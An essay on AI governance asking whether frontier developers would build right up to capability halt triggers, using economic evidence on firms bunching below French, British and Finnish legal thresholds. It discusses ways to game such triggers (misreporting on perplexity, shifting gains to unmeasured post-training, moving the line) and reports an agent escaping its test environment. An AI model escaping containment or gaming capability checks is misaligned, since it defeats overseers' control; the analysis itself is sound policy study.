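# Would AI developers build right up to a halt trigger? Evidence from firms and states that stay just below legal thresholds

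## Halt triggers, bunching and the prediction that joins them

A halt trigger is a level of measured AI capability at which a developer must stop until it has met set conditions. The capability might be designing a pathogen, breaking into protected computer networks or doing AI research without human help. Developers look for such abilities with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified dangerous or demanding task. Several proposals for governing advanced AI rely on halt triggers. They are aimed mainly at frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability available.

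Economists have long studied thresholds in more ordinary settings, such as rules that start to apply when a firm reaches fifty employees or a certain annual turnover. When such a rule is costly, firms often cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. Firms also tend to shift effort towards whatever the rule doesn't count.

If AI developers behave like other firms, we might expect them to build right up to a halt trigger and stop there, and to steer further gains into abilities that no trigger measures. Either prediction could hold without the other. A model just below the trigger leaves a thin safety margin (the distance between the permitted level and the dangerous one), so a small error in the test could let a dangerous model through. Gains in an unmeasured ability could make a model much more dangerous without changing its measured score.

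### Conditional halts and default prohibitions

A conditional halt is a rule that lets AI development continue until a model reaches a halt trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an example. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests by showing one, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work too. The paused work resumes only after the capability has been analyzed and precautions are in place, and only if the work meets certain safety thresholds.

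A default prohibition forbids development beyond some point from the start and lifts the ban only when someone has shown that going further is safe. Medicines regulation works roughly like this, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has produced the evidence. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for something close to this for AI. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. The aim is that nobody builds AI that endangers humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to do so safely. If the talks fail and China's leadership is set on racing, Lifland thinks development should resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

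A conditional halt lets work continue if a test overlooks a danger, while a default prohibition keeps work stopped if evidence is missing. A conditional halt also allows any level of capability below the trigger, and the levels just below it are the most valuable to a company in a race.

### The proposals of late 2026

Leading companies were themselves proposing such lines by the end of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of improvement in AI capabilities in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). On 30 November he followed it with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

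Two parts of the outline come close to a halt trigger. Amodei would let government block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the model presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland also quotes him as favouring blocks on models that reach certain capability thresholds when safety and security have not improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that goes into AI research. Amodei does not propose a general stop. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

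OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes the post's two principles, that the limits should be "evolving" and that progress "beyond successive capability thresholds" should require a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place. In effect, developers would have to halt at each threshold until they showed that their safeguards were sufficient.

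Much of the proposed series of thresholds is still unspecified. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would tie the first threshold to people's continuing ability to oversee the models. The proposal doesn't specify where that threshold would be, who would check compliance or what the consequence of a breach would be. It does offer a unit of measurement, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier.

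Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece (the pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If the *N* tokens that actually occur had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ).

A model that gave two tokens the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning that on average it was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity, and a model just above that minimum would be within the limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that tracking progress in prediction also tracks progress in intelligence, because the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple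 process, training a predictor on a very large body of text.

AI companies already use their own capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluator METR, describes them as levels at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. METR also lists conditions under which a company would stop deploying a model as one of the common elements.

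### How to measure bunching

Suppose a law imposes duties on every firm with 50 or more employees, at a cost of 20,000 a year, and each additional worker adds 5,000 a year to a firm's profit. A firm that grows from 49 employees to 50 gains 5,000 but pays 20,000, and it doesn't break even until it has 53. A threshold like this, where the total cost of compliance jumps, is called a notch. A firm that could choose its size exactly would stay at 49 or grow to at least 53.

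To find out whether real firms do this, economists count the firms at each size and compare the count with the number they would expect without the rule. The difference just below the threshold is called the excess mass. If they would expect 100 firms at size 49 and there are 180, the excess mass is 180 − 100 = 80 firms. Researchers usually divide this by the expected number, which gives 80/100 = 0.8 here, so that they can compare thresholds.

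The 100 firms expected without the rule can't be observed, so economists estimate that number from sizes far enough from the threshold that the rule should not have affected them. They exclude a window around the threshold, say sizes 45 to 55, fit a smooth curve to the counts on either side, and use the curve to estimate the counts inside the window. In the invented example, there are 118 firms at size 40 and 78 at size 60. The fitted curve falls by two firms with each extra employee, so it gives 100 firms at size 49.

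| Employees | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| 50 | 98 | 60 | −38 |
| 51 | 96 | 66 | −30 |
| 52 | 94 | 82 | −12 |

If the extra firms at 49 employees would otherwise have grown past the threshold, there should be a hole of about the same size just above it, and here the missing firms do add up to 80. The width of the hole shows how many workers firms gave up to escape the rule. Some that would have had 52 employees settled for 49, giving up three. Some firms remain in the hole because they do not know the rule, cannot easily adjust, or find compliance cheap.

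The estimate depends on the curve, and a wider window or a more flexible curve can change the expected number a good deal. If the rule also discourages firms far above the line, it distorts the counts used to draw the curve.

A spike can also appear when firms haven't changed their behavior. Many owners round their staff count to 50 or 100 when asked, so a survey will show spikes at those numbers whether or not a legal threshold is nearby. A rule that begins at 51 employees would then seem to cause bunching at 50. Reporting habits also distort the data, for instance when a firm copies last year's figure onto this year's form. Researchers usually check for these problems by looking at round numbers where no rule applies, comparing the years before and after the rule came in, and comparing firms' reports with records that the firms do not fill in themselves.

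This calculation requires at least hundreds of cases. There are few frontier developers, and each releases only a handful of major models a year, which is too few to fit a reliable curve. Evidence that a developer had stopped just below a trigger would have to come from other sources, such as internal plans, the timing of training runs, or design choices that make sense only because of the trigger.

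### When bunching should appear

Bunching needs a threshold that the actors know in advance, a quantity that they can control precisely, and a burden that rises sharply at the threshold. If any of these is missing, the spike just below the threshold spreads out or disappears.

A payroll threshold meets all three conditions, but it is less clear that a halt trigger would. OpenAI's post puts no number on its first limit, so developers do not yet have a specific threshold to stay just below. A regulator might also deliberately keep part of the trigger secret. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring capability with a single index that includes some private benchmarks, to make it harder to game. A developer that cannot see all the test questions cannot know exactly how close it is to the trigger.

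How precisely a firm can stay below a threshold depends heavily on what the threshold measures. An employer can control its headcount because it hires one person at a time. Similarly, a developer can watch perplexity fall during a training run and stop at a chosen value. Dangerous capabilities are harder to control. When OpenAI published the scores of its successive models, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale. A trigger based on perplexity should therefore produce tighter bunching than one defined as "can carry out a cyberattack unaided", which a developer may discover it has crossed only afterward.

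A halt seems sure to create the jump in cost that bunching requires. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped its test environment, and did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that companies should not fall behind because they are cautious.

### Four ways to respond to a line

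A spike in the data just below a threshold shows that the threshold matters to someone, but not how they responded to it, which is most of what we need to know for safety.

An actor may really hold back, as when a firm employs 49 people or a developer leaves the stronger model untrained. The rule has then achieved at least part of its purpose, but visible restraint can change less than it appears to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of an upcoming model (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) to improve security. Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the rest of Anthropic's research carried on.

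Misreporting changes the recorded quantity but not the real one. For example, a firm can leave workers off its return. Similarly, a developer could make a model look weaker on the official measure, and if that measure is perplexity, it could do so without making a false statement. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can still be arbitrarily capable. No regulator would be fooled by this, but there may be subtler tricks of the same kind.

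A third response is to shift effort to an unmeasured dimension, a feature that matters for the rule's purpose but that its threshold does not count. An employer with 49 workers can buy machines or ask for longer hours. A developer under a perplexity limit would most obviously turn to post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objects that perplexity captures only pretraining and so misses at least half the picture. OpenAI's own figures support him, showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have constrained very little of what OpenAI achieved between the two releases. Some of the similarity may come from the measurement,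 since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He took 19 reasoning models with openly published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, from its perplexity and release date. Among models of equal perplexity, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual pace remained with perplexity held constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that result applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that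 it does, and one reason for doubt is that no cap was in force during those 18 months. Under a cap, developers would have a strong incentive to move money and talent into post-training, which could push the share above 52% unless gains from post-training alone soon ran out.

Finally, actors can get the line moved by lobbying for a higher number or an exemption, or by having the measure redefined. This is easier to do and harder to condemn when the limits are meant to change. Under OpenAI's first principle, the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. That may be sensible, but someone must judge when these changes have happened, and the companies will know more than anyone about their own safety methods. Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

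## France's 50-employee rules

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many duties at once. Far more firms declare 49 employees than 50, and several teams of economists have used that gap to estimate what the duties cost. Another team has argued that most of the gap comes from how firms report their headcount, not from how many people they employ.

### What begins at 50 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, list the main duties that applied in the years they studied. A firm with 50 or more employees had to:

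- set up a works council, a body of elected employee representatives with a mostly advisory role
- form a committee on health, safety and working conditions
- accept a union representative if its workers wanted one
- share profits with its employees under a formal plan
- bear more liability for workplace accidents
- report all its labor contracts to the authorities every month
- follow a costlier procedure when dismissing ten or more workers
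- carry out a formal professional assessment of every worker over 45

*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2013) also lists a payroll tax for training, which rose from 0.9% to 1.5% at 50 employees. Firms also had to give the works council office space and a budget of 0.2% of payroll (0.3% according to Garicano and colleagues).

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) explain in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that the legal headcount used full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers counted as one employee, and that it left out apprentices and some workers on subsidized contracts. By 2015 a firm had to elect a works council only once it had reached 50 employees in at least 12 months of the previous three years, and it then had a year to hold the election.

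Since the PACTE law of 2019, some duties, including profit-sharing, begin only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years, according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022). A firm can therefore hire extra staff for a busy year or two without incurring these duties. All the studies below use data from before the change.

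### The spike at 49

Garicano and colleagues used tax records from 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, and focused on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing. Each firm reports on its tax return its average headcount across the last days of the four quarters. In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013) counted 416 manufacturers with 49 employees and 160 with 50. Gourio and Roys found that 34% of firms with 49 employees reported the same number a year later, compared with 17% of firms with 40 and 11% of firms with 59.

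To turn this pattern into a cost, Garicano and colleagues assume that managers differ in ability and that abler managers run larger firms. A manager of ability α who employs *n* workers at wage *w* makes a profit of

α*n*ᶿ − *wn* with up to 49 workers, and

α*n*ᶿ − τ*wn* − *F* with 50 or more.

Here θ is less than 1, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. The rules multiply the cost of every worker by τ and add a fixed cost *F*. A manager whose ideal firm would have 52 workers does better by stopping at 49. A more able manager will accept the costs, but only if the firm is big enough to justify them, which the authors estimate is at about 59 workers.

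Without the rules, firm sizes would follow a power law, in which the number of firms falls by a constant percentage each time size rises by a given percentage. Plotted on logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. The French data have a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above it. Beyond the valley, the line is straight again but lower, because firms there employ fewer people than they would without the rules.

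Garicano and colleagues calculate the cost per worker from the drop in the line. They set θ at 0.8, a value from earlier research. At that value, a 1% rise in the cost of labor makes a firm want about 5% fewer workers. If every large firm shrinks by 5%, the number of firms at any given size falls by about 4%. They estimate that the line drops by about 9%, so the rules must cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. This estimate depends heavily on θ, falling to 0.7% if θ is 0.9 and rising to 5.9% if it is 0.5.

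The bulge and the valley help to estimate the fixed cost, *F*, which is oddly negative. A 2.3% tax on 50 workers comes to 1.15 times one worker's annual wage, and a jump of that size should have produced a bigger spike than the one in the data. The estimate of *F* is therefore −0.94 of an annual wage, which leaves a jump at the line of only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay. The paper suggests that the record-keeping the law demands may help firms manage their staff. Even a jump this small can keep a firm at 49 workers, because a firm whose ideal size is 51 loses very little profit by employing two fewer people.

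The rules' total cost to France depends on how far wages can fall, because the rules reduce larger firms' demand for workers. If wages are free to fall, exempt small firms take on nearly 200,000 more people, and total employment hardly changes. The loss is then 1.3% of GDP, almost all of it compliance costs such as managers' time and lawyers' fees. Output lost because people work in the wrong firms accounts for only 0.02%. If wages cannot fall far enough, some of the workers larger firms no longer need stay unemployed. Because France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, the paper's preferred estimate assumes wages fall only 70% as far as they would if fully flexible. The loss is then 3.4% of GDP, with about 140,000 fewer jobs.

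The 70% figure deserves some suspicion because the authors chose it to make their model reproduce the gap in structural unemployment between France and the United States, about 2.6 percentage points. Since the 50-employee rules are the only source of unemployment in the model, this comes close to attributing the whole gap to them. Two other methods gave similar figures. Research on how the minimum wage affects other wages implied 67%, and the French Finance Ministry's economic model implied 62% after two years. But in the ministry's model, wages adjust fully in the very long run, and the loss would then be 1.3%.

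The 2013 version had reported rather different numbers: a labor cost of 1.3%, a loss of under 1% of GDP with flexible wages, and a loss of 4% to more than 5% with rigid ones. The figures for rigid wages are not directly comparable, because the earlier paper did not let wages fall at all. The labor cost itself went up between versions. The extra years of data cannot fully explain this, since the revised paper arrives at 1.7% to 2.3% whichever years it uses, so changes in the estimation probably account for the rest. (The revised paper gives the main loss as both 3.4% and 3.5% of GDP. The underlying figure is 3.45%.)

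### Why some firms have exactly 50 employees

Gourio and Roys were puzzled by the firms at or just above the 50-employee threshold. Pooling the years 1994 to 2000, they counted 9,916 firms with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51. If the rules cost a firm something every year, employing exactly 50 people makes no sense. With only a yearly payroll tax, their model produced no firms between 50 and 55 employees. Garicano and colleagues attribute the firms in this range partly to errors in measuring headcount and partly to the expense of hiring many people at once, which leads growing firms to pass through the range slowly. Gourio and Roys think it would be "incredible" for measurement error to account for all of them.

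One explanation is that firms pay much of the cost of the rules only once. A manager has to learn the rules, consult lawyers and accountants, and buy equipment, and a works council may be hard to dismantle if the firm later shrinks. A firm that has already done this has much less reason to stay below 50 employees. A firm that grew to 70 employees and then lost business might well shrink to exactly 50.

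Gourio and Roys estimate that the rules impose a one-off cost of slightly more than a year of an average employee's salary, plus a recurring tax of 0.04% of payroll. If the cost is mostly one-off, the spike at 49 employees should be smaller among firms that have already been well above the threshold, and it is. Among all firms, 2.40 times as many had 49 employees as had 50, compared with 1.47 times as many among firms that had once had more than 55.

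A one-off cost also gives firms a reason to stay below 50 employees until their growth looks likely to last, because a firm that crosses the threshold and then shrinks has wasted the money. In Gourio and Roys's model, firms wait longer when their future is more uncertain.

Garicano and colleagues reject the view that the rules impose only a one-off cost. They found that firms that had employed 50 or more people at some point in the past five years still tended to cluster at 49 employees. Those firms would already have paid a one-off cost, so it should not keep them at 49. Gourio and Roys also found some spike at 49 among such firms, so they kept a small recurring cost in their model. The evidence fits a mixture of one-off and recurring costs.

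The recurring cost estimates of 2.3% and 0.04% are harder to reconcile. The two teams fitted different parts of the data. Garicano and colleagues used firms with 10 to 1,000 employees, so a shortage of large firms raises their estimate even if the 50-employee threshold has little to do with that shortage. Gourio and Roys mainly fitted the number of firms at each size from 40 to 59 employees, where a one-off cost can explain most of the pattern. Their estimate of the gain from abolishing the rules is correspondingly small, and it is even smaller if the number of firms can adjust.

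| Study | Recurring cost | One-off cost | Loss if wages adjust fully | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and colleagues, 2013 version | 1.3% of labor costs | None | Under 1% of GDP | 4% to more than 5% of GDP |
| Garicano and colleagues, 2016 version | 2.3% of labor costs | None | 1.3% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP (wages adjust by 70%) |
| Gourio and Roys | 0.04% of payroll | About one year's salary | 0.02% to 0.27% of output | Not estimated |

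### Declared and actual headcounts

All of these estimates are based on the headcounts that employers write on their tax returns. Employers must also report each employee's start and end dates and hours worked to the social security system. When Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu used these records for 2002 to 2015 to rebuild each firm's headcount, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

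They then compared each firm's declared headcount with the rebuilt figure. Employers of all sizes seldom got the number exactly right, and about half declared too few workers even well below the threshold. At 50 actual employees the share rose to about 70%, which suggests that roughly one firm in five at that size understates its headcount because of the rules. The amounts by which firms understate also suggest this. The share understating by exactly one worker jumps at 50 actual employees, the share understating by exactly two jumps at 51, and so on up to firms with more than 70, which means that an unusually large share of firms at these sizes declare 49.

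Askenazy and colleagues tested whether the tax returns could be right and random errors in the rebuilt headcounts had blurred a real spike. Such errors would go in both directions, so there should also be a cluster of firms that declare 49 employees and have a rebuilt headcount of 48. They found no such cluster.

A firm risks little by misreporting its headcount on its tax form. The headcount generally doesn't affect its tax bill, so an error brings no penalty, and labor inspectors look for undeclared workers rather than wrong totals. Yet the declared figure is often the only one outsiders can see, so a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council has to rely on it.

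In practice, firms take on the duties when their declared headcount reaches 50, although the law uses a different count. The share of firms that have a works council, or have at least tried to elect one, jumps from about 25% to 60% at 50 declared employees but hardly changes at 50 actual employees. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had not sent the authorities any report of an election.

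Even when workers go to court, a ruling can take years. In 2009 workers at one company sued because it had not introduced profit-sharing in 2005. The outcome depended on whether the company had reached 50 employees. For November 2004, the works council's auditor calculated 50.31 employees and the employer's auditor 49.98. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure in June 2017.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted it mattered much. They pointed to heavy fines and prison sentences, the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009, and the difficulty of hiding people who have contracts and pension rights. These are good reasons to think few firms hide workers from the social security system, but they have little bearing on whether a firm registers all 52 of its workers there and reports 49 on its tax return.

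Garicano and colleagues' stronger defense is that they repeated the exercise with headcounts from social security records. The spike was weaker, but the estimated recurring cost was much the same because it comes from the lower line among larger firms, not from the spike. The two teams still disagree about whether those records show any spike.

Askenazy and colleagues' findings undermine two steps in the calculation behind the 3.4% figure. The calculation treats the output of undeclared workers as lost, but a firm that declares 49 workers and employs 52 still has the output of all 52. It also assumes that every larger firm bears the full cost of compliance, when many do not comply. Askenazy and colleagues do not offer a replacement figure or claim that the rules cost nothing.

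Some of the cost is also a transfer from owners to employees through profit-sharing, which is not in itself a loss to the economy. Profits fall by about 1,100 euros per employee when a firm declares 50 employees, or 55,000 euros in total. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about 20,000 euros of this to works councils and another 20,000 to profit-sharing. Value added per worker does not change at the 50-employee threshold, and firms on either side of it grow by similar amounts.

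If the rebuilt headcounts are right, misreporting could account for nearly all of the bunching. Some real effect may remain, since actual headcounts near the 50-employee line change slightly less from year to year than elsewhere. Misreporting also seems mostly to delay the rules' effect. Ten years after understating their size, firms were almost as likely as others to be above the line and to declare it.

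### Machines, hours and patents

Garicano and colleagues found signs that firms near the 50-employee threshold buy machines and lengthen hours instead of hiring. Investment per worker peaks around the threshold, and annual hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below it. The break at 50 is less pronounced when the researchers count whole business groups, which suggests that some groups also split their staff among subsidiaries. Flavien Moreau, a co-author of the 2022 brief on under-reporting, studied how firms replace workers with capital in *Inferring Capital-Labor Substitution from Firm Size Distortions* (2019). According to Askenazy and colleagues, his model also allows firms to understate their size, at a cost that rises with their true size.

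Misreporting could also produce some of this evidence. If a firm with 52 workers declares 49, dividing its investment by the declared figure makes investment per worker look 6% higher than it is. This can happen even though firms have no reason to falsify their investment, as Garicano and colleagues point out. The same error would inflate output per worker, which Gourio and Roys found to have a local peak at 49. The figures on hours may be more reliable because they come from social security records.

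Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the 50-employee threshold also discourages firms from innovating. An invention that helps a firm sell more will usually make it want more workers, and for a firm with 47 employees that means facing the duties that begin at 50. The think tank ITIF (2021), summarizing an early draft, reports that the authors measured innovation by patent applications, using data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007.

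Aghion and colleagues tested how firms responded to growing demand for their products, which normally leads firms to innovate more. The response was weaker among firms just below the 50-employee threshold, and a smaller share of those firms innovated at all. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimate that the rules reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%, which is as bad for people's welfare as a 2.2% cut in consumption. Four-fifths of that loss comes from individual firms innovating less, and the rest from a shift towards smaller firms and fewer new firms entering. If this is right, the usual estimates of the rules' economic cost are too low because they leave out innovation.

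The rules discourage minor innovations. Aghion and colleagues sorted patents by how often later patents cited them and by how novel their wording was, and found no negative effect on radical patents. A modest improvement might take a firm from 48 workers to 52, where the new duties could cost more than the improvement earns. A breakthrough that takes the same firm to 200 workers would easily cover that cost. Aghion and colleagues therefore argue that a firm near the threshold, if it innovates at all, has reason to aim for a breakthrough. The rules also shift innovation towards technology that replaces workers.

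These results also depend on declared headcounts, as Askenazy and colleagues point out. Firms can't misreport their way to a patent, but those that understate their size are counted in the group just below the line. If these firms innovate less than others, the data will show a dip in innovation below the line even if no firm has changed its research. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that understate their size perform worse economically than those that don't, so this could be a real problem.

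### How few firms are near the line

The average French firm has 7.5 employees, and most firms are far below the 50-employee threshold. Garicano and colleagues found that about 550 firms a year grew from 49 employees or fewer to 50 or more, while about 700 a year grew past 47. Even if the rules explain the whole difference, they held back about 150 firms a year, or fewer than one in a thousand of those below the threshold. These are declared headcounts, so some of the 150 may have grown without declaring it.

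Frontier developers would be far closer to the threshold than this, because a halt trigger set slightly above the best current models would soon matter to all of them. If several models then scored just below it, the scores alone would not show whether developers had really held back. Researchers could investigate this in France because employers had also reported a more reliable headcount to another agency for a different purpose.

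## Sales-tax and merger-notification thresholds

The French studies all concern a threshold that stayed at 50 employees. Britain raised its threshold for value-added tax (VAT) every year from 2004 to 2014, Finland abolished a payroll-tax threshold, and in 2001 the United States more than tripled the size at which companies must report a merger. These changes let economists compare similar firms with and without a threshold just above them.

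### Which firms stay below Britain's VAT line

A British business must register for VAT once its taxable turnover for the previous 12 months passes a threshold, or when it expects to pass it within 30 days. The threshold was £58,000 in 2004/05, £81,000 in 2014/15 and £90,000 in late 2024, the highest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A registered business adds VAT to its prices, at a standard rate of 20% since 2011, and claims back the VAT on what it buys.

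The tax covers all of a registered firm's sales, not only those above the threshold, so crossing by a few pounds can be expensive. Suppose a hairdresser takes £85,000 a year from customers who would go elsewhere if she charged more. Once she registers, a sixth of that money, about £14,200, is VAT. If she can claim back £2,000 on her supplies, she ends up about £12,200 worse off. A firm that sells mainly to other registered businesses may instead gain by registering early, because its customers can claim back the VAT it adds and it recovers the VAT on its own purchases.

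*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of 968,353 British companies from 2004/05 to 2014/15. The number of extra companies below the threshold was 1.36 times the number that would otherwise be expected in an average £1,000 band of turnover. The excess began about £14,000 below the threshold, and the spike was less sharp than in many other bunching studies. One likely reason is that the records include some sales, such as exports, that don't count towards the threshold. Companies did not cluster at round-number turnovers, so rounding can't explain the spike.

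In some trades, the pattern is obvious from the raw counts. *The VAT cliff edge* reports tax authority figures for 2019/20, when the threshold was £85,000. That year, 4,445 construction businesses had a turnover in the £1,000 band just below the threshold, and 1,425 were in the band just above it.

Yet 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily. Most of these registrations look deliberate, since about half of the companies registered below the threshold in 2004/05 were still registered and below it three years later. Liu and colleagues found that companies were more likely to register voluntarily if they spent a lot on supplies, sold mainly to other businesses or faced little competition. Companies with the opposite features were more likely to bunch just below the threshold. Among companies with little reason to register, the excess mass rose from about 0.5 in the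 industries that sold least to consumers to about 1.4 in those that sold most. Among companies likely to register voluntarily, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6.

The same published VAT threshold, at the same tax rate, holds back some firms and hardly affects others. Registered firms can reclaim tax, but a halt brings developers no comparable benefit, so few developers would be as indifferent to a halt trigger as the less affected firms are to the VAT threshold.

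### Racing to the line or slowing down before it

Some firms just below a threshold may have grown at full speed and stopped at the last moment, while others may have slowed down well in advance. With a halt trigger, the size of the safety margin would depend on which of these AI developers did.

Liu, Lockwood and Tam (2024), in *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold*, studied growth directly, using yearly changes in the threshold. Comparing companies near the threshold with companies far below it would have been misleading, because smaller companies tend to grow faster than larger ones. A company with a turnover of £60,000 was £1,000 below the threshold in 2006/07 but £21,000 below it in 2014/15. If it grew faster in the later year, after allowing for the state of the economy and the company's own usual growth, the greater distance from the threshold could be the reason.

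Companies' growth began to slow about £22,000 below the VAT threshold. Close to it, growth was up to 2 percentage points a year lower than it would otherwise have been, a large effect when average growth was 7%. The slowdown reached 3 points in a subsample of companies whose VAT returns showed their position more clearly. An earlier version of *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* put the slowdown at only about 1 point, so its estimated size depends on the method used.

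This looks like evidence that firms slow down early, but part of it could come from firms that grow at full speed and stop just below the threshold. Annual turnover varies a lot, and a quarter of the companies grew by 16% or more in a year. Suppose a company has a turnover of £62,000 and would have reached £90,000 the following year, but stops at £80,000 to stay below an £81,000 threshold. Its growth falls from 45% to 29%. In the study, this appears as slower growth at £19,000 below the threshold, even though the company grew almost to the threshold before stopping. Such companies cannot explain all of the slowdown, however, because growth also stayed slow among companies up to £22,000 above the threshold.

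Liu and colleagues also looked separately at companies that eventually crossed the threshold, and found no slowdown as they approached it. A minority of firms may therefore stop below the threshold while the rest grow as usual. The researchers are rightly cautious about this interpretation, because companies that cross are disproportionately those that have had several good years, which would hide any slowdown. When the researchers simulated 100,000 firms with a slowdown built in, it disappeared among the firms that crossed.

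In a survey for the British tax authority, a fifth of unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted to acting to stay below it. Of these, 47% had closed the business or stopped advertising, and 21% had turned down work. Another 16% had asked customers to buy the materials themselves, which lowers builders' turnover without reducing the amount they build. About 10% had split the business in two. The last two tactics resemble the second prediction about AI developers, because activity continues in a form the threshold does not count.

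Underreporting seems to explain less of the slowdown in Britain than of the spike in France. Near the British threshold, growth slowed in companies' costs as well as their sales. To fake this pattern, a firm would have to understate both its sales and its purchases, which would be hard to coordinate with suppliers and staff. However, the estimates for costs are less precise than those for sales, and the earlier study of bunching found some signs that companies understate their sales.

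Companies seem to hold back less below the VAT threshold when crossing it is easier. Britain's flat-rate scheme lets small firms pay a single percentage of their turnover instead of tracking VAT on every purchase and sale. Growth slowed less before the threshold among companies in the scheme. These companies chose to join, so they may differ from others in ways that affect growth, but the result held in an analysis that tried to correct for this.

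Small delays in growth add up over time. In a simulation based on Liu and colleagues' estimates, a typical company facing a £50,000 threshold was 6.2% smaller after 15 years than it would have been without one, and 16.7% smaller after 30. Evidence from Pakistan also suggests that thresholds hold back growth. In *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024) found that when the government doubled the VAT threshold from 5 million to 10 million rupees, revenue rose by about 38% at firms the old threshold had constrained.

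### Firms missing far above the line

If a threshold delays growth year after year, it should eventually affect firms far from it. A Finnish payroll tax offers a good test. From 1973 to 2009, firms paid a higher rate once their capital depreciation (the yearly loss in value of their buildings and equipment) passed a set amount. In the final years that amount was €50,500, and passing it raised the rate by about 2.5 percentage points for the firms that relied most on capital. The government repealed the rule in late 2009, and from January 2010 firms on both sides of the old threshold paid the same rate.

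Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (*Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, 2026) used records of every Finnish firm from 1996 to 2016. They compared firms just below the depreciation threshold with smaller firms, and estimated from the difference in growth that about 18% of the firms that would otherwise have crossed the threshold in a given year stayed below it. While the rule was in force, there were about 18% fewer firms above the threshold than expected. This shortfall extended to firms whose depreciation was more than eight times the threshold.

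The two figures are close for a reason, which a simplified version of their model makes clear. Suppose that every year a share *q* of small firms becomes large and a share *h* of large firms becomes small. The numbers settle down when the two flows are equal, which happens when the share of large firms is

*q* / (*q* + *h*).

If a threshold deters a fraction *p* of the firms that would have grown, the share becomes

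(1 − *p*)*q* / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *h*).

With *q* at 2% and *h* at 8%, 200 firms in every 1,000 are large without the threshold. With the threshold and *p* at 18%, the number falls to 170, a drop of 15%. The rarer large firms are without the threshold, the closer the drop comes to 18%.

Over decades, the barrier reduces the number of firms at every size above the threshold by roughly the same proportion, because large firms keep growing. A firm that failed to cross in 1995 might otherwise have grown to several times the threshold size by 2005.

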